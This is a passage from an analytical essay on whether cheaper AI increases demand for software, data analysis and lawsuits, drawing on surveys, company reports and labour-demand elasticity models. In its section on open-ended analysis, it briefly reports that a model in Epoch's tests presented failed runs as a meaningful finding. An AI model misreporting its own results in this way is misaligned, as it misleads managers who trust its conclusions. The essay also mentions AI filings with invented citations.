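Levie himself has warned that chief executives are too far from the last part of the work to see how much of it remains. They try an AI tool, like the result and forget "the next 10 or 20 things that have to happen", he wrote in a post reported in Angelo's *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering from ‘AI psychosis’* (2026). For example, an executive may be pleased with a contract that an agent has drafted, although nobody has checked its terms or connected the agent to the company's past contracts. Business Chief's *Box CEO* quotes another of his examples, an "awesome product prototype" whose code still needs review. Narayanan and Kapoor write that executives miss 90 per cent of the work, but they are paraphrasing Levie, not reporting a measurement.

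AI reduces these costs much more where the remaining work is programming, such as connecting the invoice program to the accounts, writing tests for it and repairing it later. *Harnessing Enterprise Value* (Fu, McIlwain and Ramaswami, 2026) surveyed 48 engineering leaders, most of them at start-ups. In 2026, 83 per cent used AI to test code, up from 59 per cent a year earlier, and 62 per cent used it to deploy and run software, up from 39 per cent.

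Getting data often requires permission, and AI does little to speed that up. In CXOTalk's *Why Enterprise AI Agents Lag Outside Engineering*, Levie explains that a programmer's agent can usually access all of a project's code because the programmer can. Elsewhere in a company, people constantly have to ask for access to other departments' systems. O'Reilly describes finding tasks that look perfect for an agent, then discovering that the data is scattered across four systems and having to work out who controls it. Levie has a commercial reason to stress this obstacle, but O'Reilly has run into it at his own firm.

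Testing is also harder outside software. An agent can run tests on new code and see whether anything broke. But Levie says nobody can compute whether a contract is correct, because that depends partly on what the other side will accept. The wholesaler's program falls in between. The clerks know the right answers for last month's invoices, but next month's may include a case nobody thought of.

Cheaper code hardly reduces the responsibility of owning a program. Somebody has to answer for it when the program pays a supplier twice, whether the code cost $20,000 or $20. Regular use also raises the AI bill, since the firm pays to process every invoice instead of a small sample. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's latest annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that operating costs, including tokens, had limited the use of AI at about a fifth of respondents' organisations.

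### The claim that 95 per cent of pilots fail

In August 2025, news outlets around the world reported an MIT finding that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The story contributed to a fall in technology shares. According to Fortune (2025), the finding came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report from the MIT Media Lab's NANDA initiative, and investors treated it as a judgment on AI as a whole, which went beyond what the researchers had found.

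Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, checked the report and found that the headline failure rate of 95 per cent used the wrong denominator. Of the organisations in the sample, 60 per cent had looked into AI tools made for a specific task, 20 per cent had piloted one, and 5 per cent had successfully put one into production. The 95 per cent therefore includes the 80 per cent that had never piloted such a tool. Among those that had, about one in four succeeded.

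To count as a success, a tool had to be in regular use and also have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months. The researchers defined neither word. If the clerks used the invoice program every day but it only paid for itself, the wholesaler would count as a failure. The figure also leaves out general tools such as ChatGPT, which staff used regularly at more than 90 per cent of the companies.

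Wiblin's figure of one in four isn't reliable either. The researchers conducted 52 interviews and collected 153 survey responses, and Wiblin thinks the 5 per cent comes from the interviews alone, which would make it two or three companies. If three out of ten companies with pilots succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 7 to 65 per cent, even if the ten were a random sample. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticises the report for including very little information about who took part or how the researchers collected the data.

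The researchers also had a stake in the result. They recommended AI agent frameworks as the remedy for failing pilots and named NANDA's as one of the best. Wiblin points out that all four researchers were involved with NANDA and working on such technology, and that the report did not disclose this as a conflict of interest.

Ten weeks later, a report from the Wharton business school found that 75 per cent of enterprises were already getting a positive return on generative AI. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) presents the two headlines as an apparent contradiction. Both could be roughly right, because a company can profit from its staff's use of chatbots without a custom system in production.

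### What larger surveys measured

Larger surveys suggest that between a third and a half of AI projects reach regular use, but they count different things. S&P Global (2025), a financial information company, asked about projects. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures asked about purchases (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*). Fu and colleagues at Madrona, another venture capital firm, asked large companies about pilots, in a separate survey from the one of engineering leaders. McKinsey asked how far each organisation as a whole had got with AI.

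| Survey | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | 1,006 mid-level and senior staff in North America and Europe | Organisations scrapped an average of 46% of projects between proof of concept and broad adoption |
| Tully and colleagues | 495 US decision-makers at companies already using AI | 47% of AI deals went into production |
| Fu and colleagues | 150 directors and executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | 83% of companies turned fewer than half of their pilots into scaled deployments |
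| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels, worldwide | 44% of organisations using AI were scaling it, up from 38% a year earlier |

Fu and colleagues' result sounds much worse than the others, partly because it counts companies. In their survey, 35 per cent of companies converted fewer than a quarter of their pilots, 48 per cent converted between a quarter and a half, and 17 per cent converted at least half. If each company was in the middle of its range, the average conversion rate was about 33 per cent. A Deloitte survey of several thousand managers found something similar. According to TechCentral.ie, a quarter of them had moved at least half of their trials into production.

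The meaning of "production" also varies, sometimes within one company's accounts of the same survey. In May 2025, S&P Global described the 46 per cent as projects scrapped before "broad adoption". In October, S&P Global (2025) described them as proofs of concept scrapped before production. A system that one department used for a year and then dropped would count as scrapped under the May wording but not the October one. Tully and colleagues don't define production. Their figure also covers only organisations that had already committed to exploring a product, which should raise the success rate.

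Systems that reach production may not stay in use for long either. In Fu and colleagues' survey, 77 per cent of companies reconsidered their AI suppliers at least every six months or on a rolling basis. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) summarises S&P Global's next annual survey, which found many projects stuck in limited deployment, although most respondents still thought their projects were delivering value.

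Most of these organisations stand to gain from the answer. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and many other AI companies, and its report uses the 47 per cent as evidence that AI is a boom and not a bubble. Madrona invests in AI start-ups and advises their founders on getting past the obstacles its survey describes. McKinsey sells advice on reorganising companies around AI, so it benefits from a gap between use and profit. S&P Global sells research and has less at stake in how high the number is. Official agencies such as the US Census Bureau and Eurostat sell no AI products and survey a much wider range of firms, but they ask whether a business uses AI, so their surveys don't give a success rate for pilots.

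Fu and colleagues also asked why pilots had failed to become full contracts, allowing respondents up to three reasons. Integration was the most common, at 55 per cent, followed by security, privacy or compliance at 52 per cent. Only 27 per cent chose "did not work as promised", so Fu and colleagues conclude that the products usually work. That conclusion is a little too favourable to the sellers, because a third of respondents cited doubts about the financial return and 30 per cent cited price. A product can do everything its maker promised and still not be worth the money. The two most common answers fit Levie's warning well, because they concern the work that a demonstration leaves out.

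A success rate of one in three might not be unusually low. Tully and colleagues put the rate for ordinary business software at 25 per cent, so companies were already abandoning most software trials before AI.

These surveys mostly cover large companies, but Levie expects much of the new demand to come from small ones. In McKinsey's survey, the most useful here, the share of organisations scaling AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year among those with revenue of at least $1 billion, but stayed at 22 per cent among smaller ones. This is some evidence against a rush of new buyers, but not strong evidence, because the smaller group includes companies with revenue of $900 million, and a ten-person firm with one useful script might not describe itself as scaling agents.

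### Why a lower success rate can mean more systems

Cheaper trials should lower the success rate, because firms will try ideas they would once have rejected on paper. Suppose a company runs ten pilots a year and puts five into production. Pilots then become much cheaper, while finishing a system costs the same as before, so the company runs 100 pilots and puts 15 into production.

| | Before | After |
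|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of each pilot | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Systems put into production | 5 | 15 |
| Success rate | 50% | 15% |
| Cost of finishing each system | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total spending | $450,000 | $850,000 |
| Total spending per working system | $90,000 | about $57,000 |

The success rate falls from 50 to 15 per cent, but the company gets three times as many working systems, at a lower cost each. A survey would still record it as a company that now abandons most of its pilots. The company spends an extra $400,000 to get ten more systems, so the change is worthwhile only if those systems are worth at least $40,000 each on average.

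If only four of the hundred pilots had reached production, both the rate and the number of systems would have fallen. The company might also lack the people to finish more. If its security team can approve only eight systems a year, at most eight will reach production, however many pilots it runs. Code review creates the same kind of bottleneck between writing code and releasing it.

AI project failures and AI use both rose in S&P Global's survey. The share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17 to 42 per cent in a year. Over the same year, the share of AI-investing organisations with generative AI in production rose from 41 to 60 per cent, and the share using it across the whole organisation rose from 13 to 27 per cent. Fortune (2026) reports that 72 per cent of enterprises had at least one AI system in production in early 2026, compared with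 55 per cent in 2024, though only 28 per cent called their use of AI mature.

These figures count companies with at least one system, so they can't show whether a typical company went from one system to two or from one to fifty. That would require data on how many pilots each company ran and how many survived. The research firm Omdia surveyed enterprises about the number of trials, and beSpacific's *Omdia’s 2025 AI Market Maturity Survey Data* reports that 40 per cent were running 6 to 20 proofs of concept and 18 per cent were running 21 to 50. At a success rate of one in three, a company with 12 trials would get four systems and one with 36 would get 12, so differences in the number of trials can matter as much as differences in the success rate.

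Some companies have far more AI tools in use than any list of official pilots suggests. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that the bank BBVA regularly uses more than 4,000 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular jobs. The figure comes from the company selling the product and describes a favourable customer. It also doesn't show how many other GPTs the bank's staff made and abandoned, or how many people use a typical one. But it fits Levie's prediction of many small tools better than a conversion rate does.

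### How much of the work is new

A system in regular use adds to the amount of software only if it does something the organisation would otherwise have gone without, rather than replacing a program the organisation was about to buy.

The most direct evidence is an August 2025 survey by Anthropic (2025) of 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who estimated on average that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests and experiments that would not have been worth running by hand. They also fixed more "papercuts", small annoyances that people usually put off fixing. In a separate analysis of Claude Code transcripts, 8.6 per cent of tasks were fixes of this kind.

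Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked what share of this work "no one would have done" without Claude. This was a good question, because respondents should have left out jobs that a colleague would have picked up. But they could answer only in bands of 20 percentage points, starting at 0 to 20 per cent. If Anthropic used the middle of each band to calculate the average, an engineer who thought none of the work was new would have counted as 10 per cent. Using the bottom of every band would lower the average to 17 per cent, and using the top would raise it to 37 per cent.

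The sample has bigger problems. About half of the respondents answered a general post on the company's messaging system, and the rest were among 207 people the researchers contacted directly. Enthusiastic users were probably more likely to reply. The answers were not anonymous, and the respondents described their own employer's product. Anthropic mentions these weaknesses and says the findings probably don't apply to other organisations yet.

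Taken at face value, the survey suggests that about half of the staff's extra output was new work. They used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, so the new part was about 16 per cent of everything they did. They also estimated that Claude raised their productivity by 50 per cent. If an engineer's output rose from 100 units to 150, about 24 of the extra 50 units would be work that nobody would otherwise have done, and the other 26 would be work that someone would have done eventually. This estimate multiplies several averages of people's guesses, so it is only rough, but it does suggest that a substantial part of the saving went to meeting latent demand.

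Much of this new work was never meant for production. Anthropic's pre-training team, which helps train Claude, used Claude Code largely to run more experiments. One researcher described having many copies of Claude test different approaches to the same problem. An experiment can be useful even if the team deletes the code the next day, so counting systems in production understates the value of such experiments to a research laboratory. This undercount matters less for a firm like the wholesaler, which needs a program it can use every month.

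The 27 per cent figure also dates from a period when Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were Anthropic's best models, and agents have improved a great deal since then. In April 2026 the company launched a broader survey to learn how Claude's users see AI changing their work (Anthropic, 2026). Better agents could raise the share of new work by making more projects affordable, or lower it by taking over more of the work people already did.

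### Following a project from trial to use

A good case study would report the cost of a job before AI, its full cost afterwards, and whether people were still using the system a year later. Companies seldom publish all three. Anthropic's code-tracking system, Scion, is one of the better-documented projects, but the comparison with work before agents relies on Newman's estimate, and the system is too new for anyone to know how much upkeep it will need.

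The result of a failed trial can quickly go out of date, as a smaller example from Box shows. Levie told CXOTalk that Claude Opus 4.8 had failed a task in the company's tests, but that the newer Claude Fable completed it the day before the interview. He recommends retrying almost every failed project after six months. A pilot counted as abandoned in one survey may therefore be in production by the next because a newer model can do the same task.

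A better model helps only with pilots that failed because the old model wasn't good enough. In Fu and colleagues' survey, companies were about twice as likely to blame integration or security as to blame the model. A company that abandoned an agent because its customer records were in four systems will have the same problem six months later unless someone has organized those records.

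## Do organisations ask more questions, and do the answers change decisions?

Demand for analysis could respond to cheaper AI sooner than demand for software. Somebody has to connect a program to live systems and maintain it before a firm can depend on it, while a question about data needs no more work once the person who asked has read the answer. Ramp, which runs a corporate spending platform, reports in *Meet Ramp Research* (2025) that its in-house AI analyst answered 1,476 questions from staff in four weeks, while the channel where staff ask human analysts handled 66. Ramp describes this as a 10- to 20-fold increase in the number of questions people ask.

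### Why a queue hides questions

Ramp's employees used to post their data questions on Slack, where one on-call analyst answered them. Answers took hours, which left less time to act on them. Many employees never asked, because they didn't want to make the queue longer. According to Ramp, most of the growth in questions comes from ones that people previously wouldn't have asked.

A long wait discourages people from asking questions, as a fee would, but it deters different people. A $200 fee would deter anyone whose question was worth less than $200. A three-hour wait also deters a product manager who has to decide by noon, even if the answer would be worth thousands. The unasked questions at Ramp may therefore have included some valuable ones, along with many that people were only mildly curious about.

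The AI analyst, called Ramp Research, also works in Slack. Ramp keeps its data in thousands of tables, so the agent first searches the table descriptions to find those likely to hold the answer. It can also read notes that Ramp's specialists wrote about their parts of the business, since column headings rarely make clear what the company counts as, say, an active customer. It then runs queries, inspects individual values and tries another approach if something looks wrong. The employee gets a reply within minutes, with a preview of the data, and can ask a follow-up question in the same conversation.

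### Counting the new questions

Ramp's two figures cover the same four weeks, so they compare two channels rather than the periods before and after the agent's launch. Ramp doesn't say how many questions its analysts received before the launch, but its summary implies a range. If the 1,542 questions handled by the two channels were 10 to 20 times the old total, analysts used to get between 77 and 154 in four weeks. At most 88 questions would then have moved from the analysts to the agent, and at least 1,388 would be new.

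Some of these would not have counted as separate questions before, because analysts probably dealt with follow-ups in the same thread as the original request. In its first six weeks or so, the agent answered about 1,800 questions in about 1,200 conversations, or 1.5 per conversation. At that rate, the 1,476 questions would amount to about 980 conversations, still far more than 66.

People also ask smaller questions when asking takes no effort, and they like to try out a new tool. Ramp published its figures only six weeks after launch, and they come from a test channel whose members were helping to improve the agent. A count from a year later would show how much of the interest lasted. Ramp gave a talk in March 2026 with Hex, which makes data analysis software, but the session listing, Gartner's *How Ramp Makes AI Actually Work for Analytics* (2026), has no newer figures. It says many data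 teams find that AI still struggles with their most common requests.

Other companies report heavy use of similar agents, but less precisely. GitHub's *How we built an internal data analytics agent* describes hundreds of employees running thousands of queries. Questions in GitHub's human help channel fell dramatically over the same period, so the agent replaced some of the work that analysts used to do. GitHub also reports that the agent brought in employees who had never dared to use the company's data. At incident.io, which makes software for handling technical failures, more than half the company uses an in-house data agent every week, and about half of those people use it on three or more days, according to *Institutional knowledge doesn't scale*. These figures come from a couple of months after launch, so curiosity is less likely to explain the use than at Ramp.

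*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes how the agent finds the right dataset among 70,000, but doesn't count the questions it answers. The team behind the agent estimates that it saves two to four hours per query, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*. That estimate makes sense only for analyses that somebody would otherwise have done, though answers to other questions may still be useful. Emma Tang, who leads the team, considers it a larger benefit than the time saved that people now get analysis they couldn't have produced however much time they had.

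By September 2026, nearly all of OpenAI's product team and more than two-thirds of its sales and marketing organisation were analysing company data with agents, according to OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026). That page advertises a data agent to customers, and GitHub's agent runs on a product that GitHub sells. All four companies are also technology firms with extensive databases and staff used to new tools. Their experience is good evidence that such firms had many unasked questions, but it is a poor guide to how many unasked questions a hospital or a wholesaler has.

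### What an answer is worth

None of these companies measured whether the answers changed what anybody did. Economists judge an answer by its value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding with the answer rather than without it.

Suppose a firm is considering a product launch that has a 60 per cent chance of gaining $50,000 and a 40 per cent chance of losing $50,000. If the firm launches without further research, its expected gain is 0.6 × $50,000 − 0.4 × $50,000 = $10,000. With a perfect forecast, it would launch only if the product was going to succeed, so its expected gain would be 0.6 × $50,000 = $30,000. The forecast is worth the difference, $20,000.

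The firm should launch without the forecast if it costs $25,000, but if AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the firm should buy it and will be $18,000 better off on average. The firm's demand for this analysis was latent, because the forecast was useful at the higher price but not worth buying.

A forecast that can't change the choice is worth nothing. Suppose the bad outcome were a gain of $5,000 instead of a loss. The firm would launch either way, so it would gain nothing by finding out which outcome to expect. The same is true if the manager has already signed the contracts, or wants the forecast only to support a decision she has made.

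Real forecasts are also sometimes wrong. Suppose this one is right with probability *a*, whether the product will succeed or fail. A firm that follows it has an expected gain of $50,000 × [0.6*a* − 0.4(1 − *a*)], which simplifies to $50,000*a* − $20,000.

| Chance that the forecast is right | Expected gain from following it | Compared with launching anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30,000 | +$20,000 |
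| 90% | $25,000 | +$15,000 |
| 70% | $15,000 | +$5,000 |
| 60% | $10,000 | 0 |
| 50% | $5,000 | −$5,000 |

At 60 per cent accuracy the forecast is worthless, because the firm would do just as well by always launching. At 50 per cent, a firm that trusted the forecast would be $5,000 worse off than without it, while a firm that knew how unreliable it was would ignore it and lose nothing. Cheap analysis can therefore make decisions worse if people don't know how often it is wrong.

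The example also shows when a check is worth paying for. If an analyst charges $3,000 for a check that raises the forecast's accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent, the firm should pay, because the extra accuracy is worth $10,000. If the stakes were a hundred times smaller, the same check would add only $100, and nobody would pay $3,000 for it. Many of the extra questions that cheap AI prompts probably have stakes this small, and people will act on the answers without checking them.

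Ramp expects its benefits to come from large numbers of small decisions, such as price adjustments. It compares them to counting cards, where a one- or two-point advantage is hardly noticeable in a single hand but adds up over thousands. In the launch example, each percentage point of accuracy is worth $500. If Ramp's 1,476 questions each improved a decision a hundredth the size of the launch by two points, the total gain would be about $15,000. The gain could be far larger if a few of the questions concerned major decisions. But the two-point improvement is a guess, and Ramp offers no measurement to support it. The company could test it by asking employees to write down what they plan to do before they see an answer, then counting how often they do something else.

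In one of OpenAI's examples, an employee asked why use of a ChatGPT feature had dropped in December, and the agent traced the drop to a fault in how the company recorded usage. Without that answer, a team might have spent weeks trying to fix a feature that people were still using. Xu and colleagues don't report what the employee did next.

### Errors and the cost of checking

At first, Ramp asked its specialists to check the agent's answers in their own areas. Their work grew with the number of questions, so the original queue returned, much as code review became a bottleneck when agents wrote more code. Ramp now gives the agent test questions on important topics and checks both its answers and the steps behind them, such as which tables it used. OpenAI compares its own agent's results with those from hand-written queries, and GitHub runs each test question several times. These tests take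 much less work than checking every answer, but they can't catch mistakes on topics that nobody thought to test. None of the three companies publishes the share of answers that are right.

Many mistakes in data analysis are hard to see. Suppose the wholesaler's manager asks an agent which customers are buying less. The agent combines the list of orders with the list of deliveries, but one customer's orders have started to arrive in two parts, so each order appears twice. The customer seems to be buying more than before when it is buying less. The query runs without an error message, and the chart looks normal. Xu and colleagues mention this kind of faulty match as a common way for results to go wrong without warning.

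Answering more questions produces more of these mistakes, even if accuracy stays high. If analysts answer 66 questions and get 98 per cent right, they make about one mistake. If an agent answers 1,476 and gets 95 per cent right, it makes about 74. The people who get the wrong answers are also less likely to notice, because these agents are partly for employees who can't read or write a query.

Tang told VentureBeat that the agent's overconfidence was a big problem. It would settle on a table too quickly and start its analysis, so the team instructed it to spend longer comparing the alternatives. At incident.io, an audit of the notes that guide its agent found two that applied to the same phrase about annual revenue. The agent could have followed either, so two managers who asked the same question might have brought different figures to the same meeting.

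Better models won't correct poor records. OpenAI has many tables that look alike, but only some include people who use ChatGPT without logging in. If one of the wholesaler's customers changed its name last year, an agent might report one lost customer and one new one. Tang advises other companies to clean and label their data and decide which source to trust. At Ramp and GitHub, specialists from across the company had to write down what they knew before the agents could work well. The full cost of an answer includes a share of that work, and the share is larger for a firm like the wholesaler, with a few questions a month, than for a company with thousands of questions.

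### Open-ended analysis

Looking up a number is easier than deciding what to investigate and what the results mean. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, has tested models on its own work of this harder kind. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. The best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

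In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do, which would have misled a manager who read only the conclusion.

The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the standard for employees, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities.

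A draft that falls short of Epoch's demanding standard can still be useful, but someone has to find and correct its mistakes. That takes time, and it requires expertise the buyer may have hoped to do without. Some simple jobs no longer need most of this correction. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Many of the questions at Ramp are probably more like the chart task than the pilot experiment.

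### Managers' attention

In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so plenty of information makes attention scarce. By his reasoning, an organisation that produces ten times as many reports will not make ten times as many good decisions, because its managers have no more time to read them.

Attention doesn't seem to have been a serious limit at Ramp. If each of the 1,476 answers took five minutes to read, the 300 users spent an average of about 25 minutes each reading them over four weeks. Attention is a more serious limit when many people send their analyses to the same reader. An investment committee that meets for one hour a week can't consider 50 proposals properly, even if AI has produced an excellent forecast for each.

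An organisation can also use AI to do some of the reading. If Hill's hypothesis about automated checking holds, a committee that used to judge proposals on three criteria could have AI score them on twenty, and score early drafts too.

Using AI to check more cases may save human reviewers time or take up more of it. Suppose a bank checks 1,000 of its 10,000 daily payments and sends 5 per cent of those to an investigator, who gets 50 cases. If AI lets the bank check all 10,000 and it still sends on 5 per cent, the investigator gets 500. The workload stays at 50 only if the system becomes accurate enough to send on 0.5 per cent. Hill points out that human review could rise or fall depending on these rates, and treats the outcome as a question for research.

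Extra checks may also add less information than they seem. Hill cites a study in which nine leading models judged whether one statement followed from another. The models made many of the same mistakes, so together they were about as informative as two independent judges. A manager who gets favourable answers about a launch from nine models should therefore not count them as nine independent opinions. If all the models worked from a summary that left out a crucial doubt, none could recover it. Hill cites a similar argument from public administration, in which Kim and colleagues say that officials can have abundant AI-generated information and still be unable to verify it.

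### Cheaper lawsuits

Courts record every case, so they provide some of the best evidence on volume outside software. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examines about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts from fiscal year 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 6,423 afterwards, an increase of 54.7 per cent. The total number of civil cases rose by only 2.9 per cent.

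Cases with lawyers fell by about 1,000 a quarter. Even if all those plaintiffs had switched to representing themselves, more than half of the extra self-represented cases would still be new. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer had barely changed for years before 2022, then rose by about three percentage points a year. One would expect a gradual rise if people were slowly learning to use AI for legal documents, though Cohen-Sasson describes an association, not a cause.

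Cohen-Sasson looked for AI more directly by searching the text of 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, for signs of AI writing, such as unusually even sentence lengths and words common in AI text. Among complaints that plaintiffs wrote without a court's standard form, the share with strong signs of AI was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release. But the increase over the old average accounts for about 35 per cent of recent self-represented cases. If the two samples are comparable, either the method misses a lot of AI use or something else has also encouraged people to sue.

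Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* estimates that more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, had signs of AI drafting, compared with almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) adds that the result excludes debt collection cases and also holds for San Francisco. According to the Stanford report, one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their own method with filings that cited invented cases, where AI had almost certainly been used. The estimates show how common AI drafting has become but not whether it has led to more lawsuits, since people may use AI to write complaints they would have filed anyway.

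The complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged looked more professional than the others, with 37 per cent more legal citations for their length, but courts dismissed more of them (61.1 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent). The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered. AI may have written poor arguments, or it may have led people to file weak cases that they would once have dropped. The second explanation would fit the insurer's list of projects, where a lower cost brings in projects that are worth less.

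Some people have probably benefited. Of the flagged complaints, 79.4 per cent came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2 per cent of other complaints, so AI seems to have brought new people to court, not only habitual litigants. If self-represented plaintiffs bring more cases and still win the same small share, more of them will win. Cohen-Sasson also notes that people can value a hearing even when they lose. However, the share of self-represented plaintiffs who qualified for a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent, so the growth doesn't come mainly from the poorest.

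A pointless lawsuit uses up the time of the judge and the defendant, whereas a pointless question to Ramp's agent wastes mostly the time of the employee who asks it. Plaintiffs have little reason to consider the time they take from others, so the number of lawsuits can rise until additional ones do more harm than good. The same can happen inside a company when one department sends another long AI-written reports and expects a reply.

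Companies that collect mortgage payments already face this problem. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) describes a wave of suits from people without lawyers. The companies' attorneys say these suits contain invented citations and arguments that have failed before. In British Columbia, appeal judge Susan Griffin warned litigants that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). In November 2026, a Florida appeal court went further with a disbarred attorney accused of flooding a trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated. It banned him from filing anything more in his case without a lawyer, which brings back the cost that AI had removed (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*).

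## When extra demand makes up for the human work saved

Staff at Ramp asked 10 to 20 times as many data questions once they had an AI analyst, yet the company's human analysts answered fewer than before. Jevons calculated coal use by multiplying the number of works by the tons each one burned. We can calculate the hours people spend on software the same way, by multiplying the number of projects by the human hours in each. AI cuts the hours per project, so people have as much work as before only if the number of projects grows enough to make up for it.

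### When labour is the only cost

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, works out how much growth is enough in the simplest case. Let L be the total hours of labour, A the output per hour, and D(p) the quantity that buyers want at price p. Then

L = D(p) ÷ A

If labour is the only cost and competition keeps the price equal to the cost, then p = w ÷ A, where p is the price, w is the hourly wage and A is output per hour. When output per hour rises by one per cent, the price falls by about one per cent, and buyers want about ε per cent more, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Each unit takes about one per cent less labour, so total hours change by about ε − 1 per cent. Hours rise if the elasticity is above one and fall if it is below one.

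This is also the threshold for total spending, because everything buyers spend goes on labour.

### What AI adds to the calculation

AI breaks that link, because some of the buyers' money now goes on computing. Suppose a software project takes 100 hours of human work at $100 an hour, so it costs $10,000. With AI it takes 40 hours and $1,000 of computing, so it costs $5,000. To keep total hours steady, buyers have to commission 2.5 times as many projects. If the price halves along with the cost, the elasticity this requires is

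ln(100 ÷ 40) ÷ ln(10,000 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 1.32

Buyers would then spend $12,500 for every $10,000 they spent before. If the elasticity were exactly one, they would still spend $10,000, but a fifth of it would go to computing, so human hours would fall by a fifth. Some of the money spent on computing also goes to people, such as those who build data centres, but few of them are programmers or analysts.

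If the contractor instead charges $7,500 and keeps $2,500 as profit, buyers still have to commission 2.5 times as many projects. But the price has fallen by only a quarter, so the required elasticity rises to about 3.2. The table repeats the calculation for projects that need less and less human work, assuming computing still costs $1,000.

| Human hours per project | Full cost | Growth in projects needed | Elasticity needed if buyers get the whole saving | Elasticity needed if buyers get half |
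|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $5,000 | 2.5 times | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| 20 | $3,000 | 5 times | 1.34 | 3.7 |
| 10 | $2,000 | 10 times | 1.43 | 4.5 |
| 1 | $1,100 | 100 times | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.1 | $1,010 | 1,000 times | 3.0 | 11.6 |

If buyers get the whole saving, cutting the human work per project from 40 hours to 20 hardly changes the elasticity needed, because the price falls almost as fast as the hours. The elasticity needed rises more over the last few hours, because the price can't drop below the $1,000 of computing, a tenth of the original price, while the number of projects needed to make up for the saved work keeps growing. As the hours approach zero, the elasticity needed grows without limit.

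Cheaper computing makes the condition easier to meet if each project still takes the same number of human hours. If the computing in the 40-hour project were free, the price would fall to $4,000 and the threshold would return to one. But cheaper computing also gives firms a reason to use AI for more of those 40 hours of work.

At the companies in the revised Jellyfish study, labour per finished task fell by about 12 per cent after they adopted agents. If the agents cost a third of what they saved, and buyers got the rest, the price of a task would fall by 8 per cent, and the elasticity of demand would have to be about 1.5 to make up for the labour saved. We can't infer from the measured elasticities for tokens whether demand for finished software is that elastic.

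### Who gets the saving

Pass-through makes a large difference in these examples, and it depends on who does the work. If the wholesaler's manager builds the invoice program with an agent, the firm gets the whole saving because it is both seller and buyer. If the manager hires a contractor, the price will fall only if other contractors offer to do the job for less. A supplier whose customers can't easily switch can keep most of the saving for years. Its owners may spend the profit on something else, which creates work for people other than programmers.

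Demand can grow for reasons other than price. Bessen mentions that new technology may improve a product's quality, fit it more closely to the customer or deliver it sooner. Suppose faster delivery alone makes buyers want 25 per cent more projects. In the 40-hour example, the lower price then has to double the number of projects instead of multiplying it by 2.5, so an elasticity of one is enough.

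Rising incomes can also increase demand. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) criticises standard models of production for leaving out demand. It points out that richer households don't necessarily want more cars or fridges, but tend to want more health care. If AI makes the whole economy richer, analysts may therefore gain work at hospitals but not at fridge makers.

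### The conditions for more human work

The two conditions that Steele and Cruz set, on demand and on human skill, leave out who gets the saving and whether workers can move. With those added, cheaper AI work increases human work in an occupation when:

1. buyers respond strongly to lower prices;
2. sellers pass on most of the saving;
3. each extra project still needs human work that AI can't replace;
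4. workers can move into that work.

If workers can't move, employers will have vacancies and former programmers will be unemployed at the same time.

Steele and Cruz illustrate the need for irreplaceable human work with the example of a firm that uses 10 units of software and 10 units of analyst time to produce 10 reports. AI then makes the software twice as effective. If software is a poor substitute for analysts (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), the firm produces about 13.3 reports with the same analyst time. If it is a good substitute (an elasticity of 5), the firm produces about 14.8.

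The gap widens as the software improves. In the first case, even infinitely good software could only double the analysts' output to 20 reports, so a firm that wanted 30 would need at least 50% more analyst time. In the second case, good enough software could produce 30 reports, or 3,000, without any more analyst time, so even strong demand would not lead to more hiring.

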